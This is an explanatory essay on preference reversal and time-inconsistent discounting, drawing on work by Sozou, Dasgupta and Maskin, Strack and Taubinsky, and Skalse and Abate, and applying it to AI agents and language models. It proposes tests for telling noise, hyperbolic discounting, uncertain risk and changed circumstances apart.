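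Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's model to people who doubt that they will be paid, and find that an observer could mistake exponential discounters for hyperbolic ones. Greater tolerance of risk typically makes their behaviour look more hyperbolic.

All of this depends on the agent knowing how long the offer has lasted, which a language model in a fresh session does not.

### Payments that may come early

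Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" both for differences between separate choices and for a change of mind within one choice. Sozou's model explains only the differences between choices. Dasgupta and Maskin go further and write that Sozou's agent should become more determined to wait as time passes. The algebra above does not support this, because the agent allowed for its later, lower estimate of the risk when it first compared the payments.

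In their own model, an agent that is unsure when a reward will arrive does change its mind. Their example is a blackbird that can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries hold more calories and usually ripen later. However, either crop may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat the fruit before the blackbird does.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and usually ripen on day 4, and the blackberries are worth 150 and usually ripen on day 8. Each crop has a 10% chance of ripening on each earlier day, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.2 per day. The table shows the expected calories from watching each bush if nothing has ripened and no crows have come.

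| Days elapsed | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 91.3 |

The bird should start with the blackberries and switch to the raspberries soon after day 3. The blackberries are attractive partly because they may ripen early, and that chance shrinks with each day they stay unripe. The raspberries lose their chance of ripening early too, but this matters less because they will soon be ripe anyway.

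Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a switch in this direction occurs under fairly general conditions. At every moment, the sooner reward must be at least as likely as the later one to arrive right then, but its expected gain at that moment must not be greater. The result can fail if only the sooner reward can come early, because then only that reward loses appeal as time passes.

To an observer, the bird behaves like Fiona, switching from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both draw near. But the switch raises the bird's expected calories, and at the start it would not give up anything to prevent itself from switching.

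The same behaviour becomes a mistake when the arrival times are exact. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that animals cannot observe how arrival times vary, so they have evolved an urge that suits the typical case. The two economists use this to explain experiments that the psychologists Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie ran with pigeons in the 1970s. The pigeons chose between less food sooner and more food later, both at fixed times, and could change their choice before the food came. They could also peck a third key that removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used this key often in early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

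The model accounts for these results, but Dasgupta and Maskin already knew them when they wrote it. They say that a proper test would examine the choices each species faces in the wild. An equivalent test would be easier with artificial agents. An experimenter could train some agents where payments often come early and others where they never do, then tell both groups the exact payment dates. If the explanation is right, only the first group should switch.

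### A switch planned from the start

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt describe an agent that collects a steadily growing resource in period 20. The agent can work out that date at the beginning. At a discount rate of 5% per period, the value of collecting in period τ is proportional to τe^(−0.05τ), which is highest at τ = 1/0.05 = 20.

The agent's discount rate never changes, but an experimenter might still think that the agent loses patience. Offered a choice between collecting in period 15 and collecting in period 20, it waits, because the resource grows by 33% in that time and the agent requires only 28.4%. Offered a choice between periods 20 and 25, an equally long delay, it collects in period 20, because the resource would grow by only 25%. The agent would give the same two answers if the experimenter asked in period 1.

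Tannira and Bettencourt argue that whether to wait depends only on the difference between the growth rate of the reward and the discount rate, so slower growth has the same effect on a choice as faster discounting. Food that spoils, for example, will seem more steeply discounted than money. They call for experiments that vary how rewards grow, fluctuate and perish separately from the risk of losing them. The choice between $100 and $150 avoids part of this problem because both amounts are fixed.

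### When tastes vary at random

In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when the day came. Economists have called this a canonical example of preference reversal. Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021) shows that people with consistent preferences could have produced the same figures.

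Suppose that on the day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by one unit of utility, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by five. People who do not know a week ahead how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance (38% plus a fifth of 62%), and 20% choose it on the day. Everyone who changes their choice moves to the unhealthy snack, even though nobody has been inconsistent.

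Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem says how far such explanations reach. It concerns an agent that ranks some options at one date and ranks them again later, when its tastes may have changed. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The options lie on a line, such as the share of a task to finish today. At the later date, the agent has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side.
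- The observer knows the agent's complete first ranking and the exact probability of each later ranking.
- A time-consistent agent also knows these probabilities, and its first ranking follows the average of its later utilities.

The data then rule out a time-consistent agent only if the later ranking of some pair of options reverses the first with probability one. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that found such a reversal.

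The reason is easiest to see with two options, which always lie on a line. Suppose an agent first prefers the $150 but later takes the $100 with probability p, and the $100 is better by one unit of utility in the cases where the agent takes it. The agent was right to prefer the $150 at first if waiting is better by more than p / (1 − p) units in the remaining cases. If p is 99%, waiting has to be better by more than 99 units in the remaining 1% of cases. Unless p is exactly one, there is always some advantage to waiting in the remaining cases that would be large enough to justify the first preference.

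Fiona takes the $100 in month 3 every time, so her choices do rule out a time-consistent agent. Varying tastes could in principle explain an agent that switches 99% of the time, but this is far-fetched, since few events make waiting for an extra $50 so important. A researcher who knows a limit on how much tastes vary can therefore rule out more, and Strack and Taubinsky prove a version of their result for this case. Even a reversal that happens every time would not prove that the discount function is the cause. The agent might have misjudged its future tastes, or resisting temptation might take effort.

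Measuring the size of an inconsistency is harder still. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to split a task equally between two dates. When the first date arrives, they do 45% of the work on average, with some variation. The usual method, with one plausible assumption about how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, gives a β of 0.67, a strong present bias. Other assumptions about what people learn between planning and working fit the same data equally well, and under them β can be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 means people favour the future.

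An observer can test for time inconsistency if the agent can name a price. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead, and an 80% chance that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one. On average, the healthy snack is worth only 20 cents more to them. If they were consistent, that average would equal the $1 they would pay in advance, provided that money is worth the same to them in every mood. Strack and Taubinsky suggest using money paid far in the future, since little that happens in a week would change its value.

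In most published studies, people who revise their choices move towards immediate gratification. Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence, so they do not dismiss the existing experiments. But they also show that random changes matter a great deal. In one food experiment that measured switching twice, the correlation between the two measurements was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explained only about 4% to 11% of the variation.

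### Models whose answers vary between samples

A language model at its usual settings picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so even unlikely answers have some small probability, and no reversal can have probability one. Strack and Taubinsky also prove that if every option is the later favourite at least sometimes, a time-consistent agent could have made the choices. Applied literally, their results would mean that no pattern of sampled answers could show that a model was inconsistent.

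The literal reading, that varying choices reflect changing tastes, assumes too much about the model. In the snack example, people's tastes change because they learn how hungry they are. When researchers send a model the same prompt 100 times, it receives no new information between answers, so the variation is in how it chooses and need not reflect any change in its preferences.

Randomness can still imitate a reversal. Suppose a model chooses to wait 80% of the time, and researchers ask it twice in separate sessions. In 16% of pairs it will wait and then take the $100, and in another 16% it will take the $100 and then wait. Equal numbers in both directions suggest noise. But if taking the $100 is final, an agent can only switch from waiting to taking it. An agent that reconsiders three times, with the same 80% chance of waiting each time, will take the $100 in 49% of runs, which will look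 like growing impatience.

Researchers can remove the randomness by making the model always give its most probable answer, but this exaggerates small differences. A model that chooses to wait in 51% of samples at first and 49% later would appear to reverse completely. Comparing the estimated probability of waiting at each date is more informative. If only the date has changed, a consistent model should wait equally often at both dates, provided the amount of randomness in its choices stays the same.

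Prices are even more informative. At the start of a round, Fiona would ask for $125 in month 5 to give up $100 in month 4. In month 3, she would ask for $200. Random variation around a stable value would not move the average price from $125 to $200, so it would be hard to explain a similar shift in a model's prices as noise.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If researchers knew what an agent was trying to achieve, they could check whether a reversal helped it do so. They can try to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate asked in 2024 how much of the reward function this method can recover, even with unlimited data, when the agent's discounting is not exponential.

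They studied agents that usually choose the best action but sometimes choose a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. For naive and sophisticated planners, behaviour then reveals only the differences in value between the actions available in each situation. Many reward functions share the same differences. Their gym example illustrates the problem if we add a second set of rewards:

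| Event | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

A naive planner that discounts by 1 / (1 + t) behaves the same way under functions A and B. At the start, buying the membership is worth 1 and going home is worth 0, so it buys. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home. Its occasional errors would also be equally frequent under both functions. Yet under A the agent wanted to get fit and gave up, while under B it liked owning a membership and never meant to exercise. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell whether the agent had abandoned its plan or carried it out.

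The difference between A and B matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Without discounting, the best plan under A is to buy the membership and exercise, for a total of 13, while the best plan under B is to buy the membership and go home, for a total of 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguity is typical. In nearly any environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, whatever the true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but a different best policy for an exponential discounter. This holds unless the observed agent and the exponential discounter discount the first step equally. Even then, some environments leave the same ambiguity unless the two discount every possible delay equally.

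These results cover behaviour in only one environment, and a second may reveal more. Suppose the gym let the agent make a binding choice at the start. Under A, it would commit to exercising, which is worth 1, because buying the membership and going home is worth −1. Under B, it would commit to buying the membership without exercising, which is worth 1, because exercising as well would lower the value to 0.5.

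The results also do not cover an agent that maximises its average reward, such as one following Fiona's long-run rule, because averaging is not a form of discounting. They do cover such an agent when all episodes have the same length, because the average then ranks plans in the same order as the total.

### Three verdicts

Once an observer has ruled out noise, a reversal can mean that the agent is failing to meet its own objective, that its objective is wrong for its users, or that circumstances have changed.

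To show that an agent fails its own objective, we have to know the objective and measure a loss. If Fiona wants the highest long-run income, her switch in month 3 is a failure, because it earns her $25 a month instead of $30. An agent fails in the same way if its training score counts time from the start of an episode but it cannot see how much time has passed. Adding a clock or a memory could correct this without changing the score.

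An agent trained to maximise its gain per month from now does what its training rewards when it switches its choice in month 3. That objective is wrong for a user who wants the most income over a year. More training on the same score would only make the switch more reliable, so the designers need to change the score.

A reversal may need no correction if circumstances have changed, as when Fiona takes the $100 to be free for a new client's $60 job. The change in the blackbird's circumstances is harder to see, because all the bird learns is that nothing has ripened yet. An observer who records the payments and dates but not what the bird has learned will miss this change.

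When a language model reverses a preference, it can be hard to tell whether the model is failing at its objective or pursuing it. Nobody gave the model a time preference, and its answers may imitate what people write, so it often has no objective of its own to judge the reversal against. A user's objective is easier to establish. If the user asked for the highest income over the year, a switch that lowers that income is a failure at the task, whatever the model was maximising.

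### Is inconsistency a defect in itself?

The most familiar argument that preference reversal is irrational is that others can exploit it. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) applies this argument to what Ahmed considers the best justification for discounting, that you may care less about your distant future because there will be less of you around to have it. Ahmed argues that the usual version of this justification supports only an exploitable, and therefore irrational, form of discounting.

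Callender replied to such arguments that an exploiter has to exist and know the agent's prices. This reply is weaker for AI agents than for people. Anyone with access to a model can ask fresh copies of it the same question until they find the point where it switches. They can then use the money pump that cost Fiona $36 on other copies, for as many rounds as the copies' owners allow.

Unreliable commitments are a problem even if nobody exploits the agent. A user may approve a plan to wait for the $150 and sign a contract that depends on the money. If the agent will rank the payments differently in month 3, it will not carry out the plan. The user must then check the agent at every step or add a restriction that prevents the switch, and so must other agents that rely on its promises.

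The best argument against penalising reversals starts from the fact that consistency does not make an agent good at anything. An agent that always plans to take the $100, and does, is consistent but earns $25 a month, the same as Fiona earns when she switches. If designers penalised every change of plan, their agent might learn never to plan to wait, or to ignore news. A blackbird that ignored news and kept watching the blackberries on day 4 would expect 91 calories instead of 100. Observers often cannot tell whether news has arrived, so a rule against reversals would penalise many good decisions along with the bad ones.

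This is a strong objection to using consistency as a measure of how well an agent performs, but a weaker one to the argument from commitments. A user whose agent always takes the $100 at least knows from the start how much money is coming and when, and can replace the agent or change its instructions. To preserve this advantage without forbidding useful changes, an agent could keep to its plan unless it can point to something besides the date that has changed. This rule would allow Fiona's switch for the $60 job but not her switch in month 3.

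### Tests that separate the causes

Several tests can use the choice between $100 in four months and $150 in five. In the table, "growth from now" is Fiona's rule. The hyperbolic discounter and the agent with an uncertain risk value only the two payments, and the agent whose circumstances change follows the long-run rule. The outside reward rate is what an agent could earn in the fifth month if it had already taken the $100.

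| Test | Growth from now | Hyperbolic discounting | Uncertain risk, updated | Changed circumstances | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer if nothing else differs | Answers vary |
| Vary H alone | Switches at 2 months | Switches at a point that depends on k | Switches at a point that depends on k | No switch | No pattern |
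| Raise the outside reward rate | No effect | No effect | No effect | Takes the $100 if the rate exceeds $50 a month | No pattern |
| Reduce wealth | Switches at a longer horizon, if savings compound | No effect | No effect | May switch if short of cash | No pattern |
| Offer a binding commitment to wait | Pays for it if it foresees the switch | Pays for it if it foresees the switch | Does not pay | Does not pay, to stay flexible | No pattern |
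| Measure the agent's score after a switch | Long-run income falls | Falls, judged from the start | Does not switch while waiting | Rises | Falls on average |

Varying H cannot distinguish the hyperbolic discounter from the agent with an uncertain risk, because both start with the same discount function. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to return to the same offer later and let the agent know how long the offer has lasted. Only the hyperbolic discounter will then take the $100.

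Fiona's rule and hyperbolic discounting also look alike, but they predict different switching points. Fiona switches at 2D, where D is the delay, so her rule has no parameter to estimate. A hyperbolic discounter switches at 2D − 1/k, which depends on k. If a hyperbolic discounter switches at one month when the delay is one month, k must be 1, and it should switch at five months when the delay is three. For the same two delays, Fiona would switch at two months and six months.

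An agent that thinks a payment might come early would resemble the hyperbolic discounter when H varies, and would also switch while it waits. But it would not pay for a commitment, and switching would raise its expected score if early payments really were possible.

Offering commitment is the least reliable of these tests if the experimenter only records whether the agent accepts. Strack and Taubinsky warn that people with inconsistent preferences may decline because they value flexibility, and that others may accept by mistake. A naive planner will see no reason to pay for commitment, since it already expects to carry out its plan. It is safer to bind a random subset of agents to their first choice, let the rest revise theirs, and compare what the two groups earn.

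When testing language models, the experimenter should also present the options in both orders and describe the payments in unfamiliar terms. A model that imitates what people write about money may match the hyperbolic column when the question resembles a textbook example, but no column otherwise.

The score test is the closest to conclusive, but it needs the most information. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the experimenter can use the training score. It should be measured over whole rounds, because switching will always score better than not switching if the score restarts at every decision. If the users want something different from what the training score measures, the experimenter should also calculate the result using the users' goal. An agent that does well on the training score but badly on the users' goal needs a different objective, while one that does badly on both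 may need better information or a longer memory.
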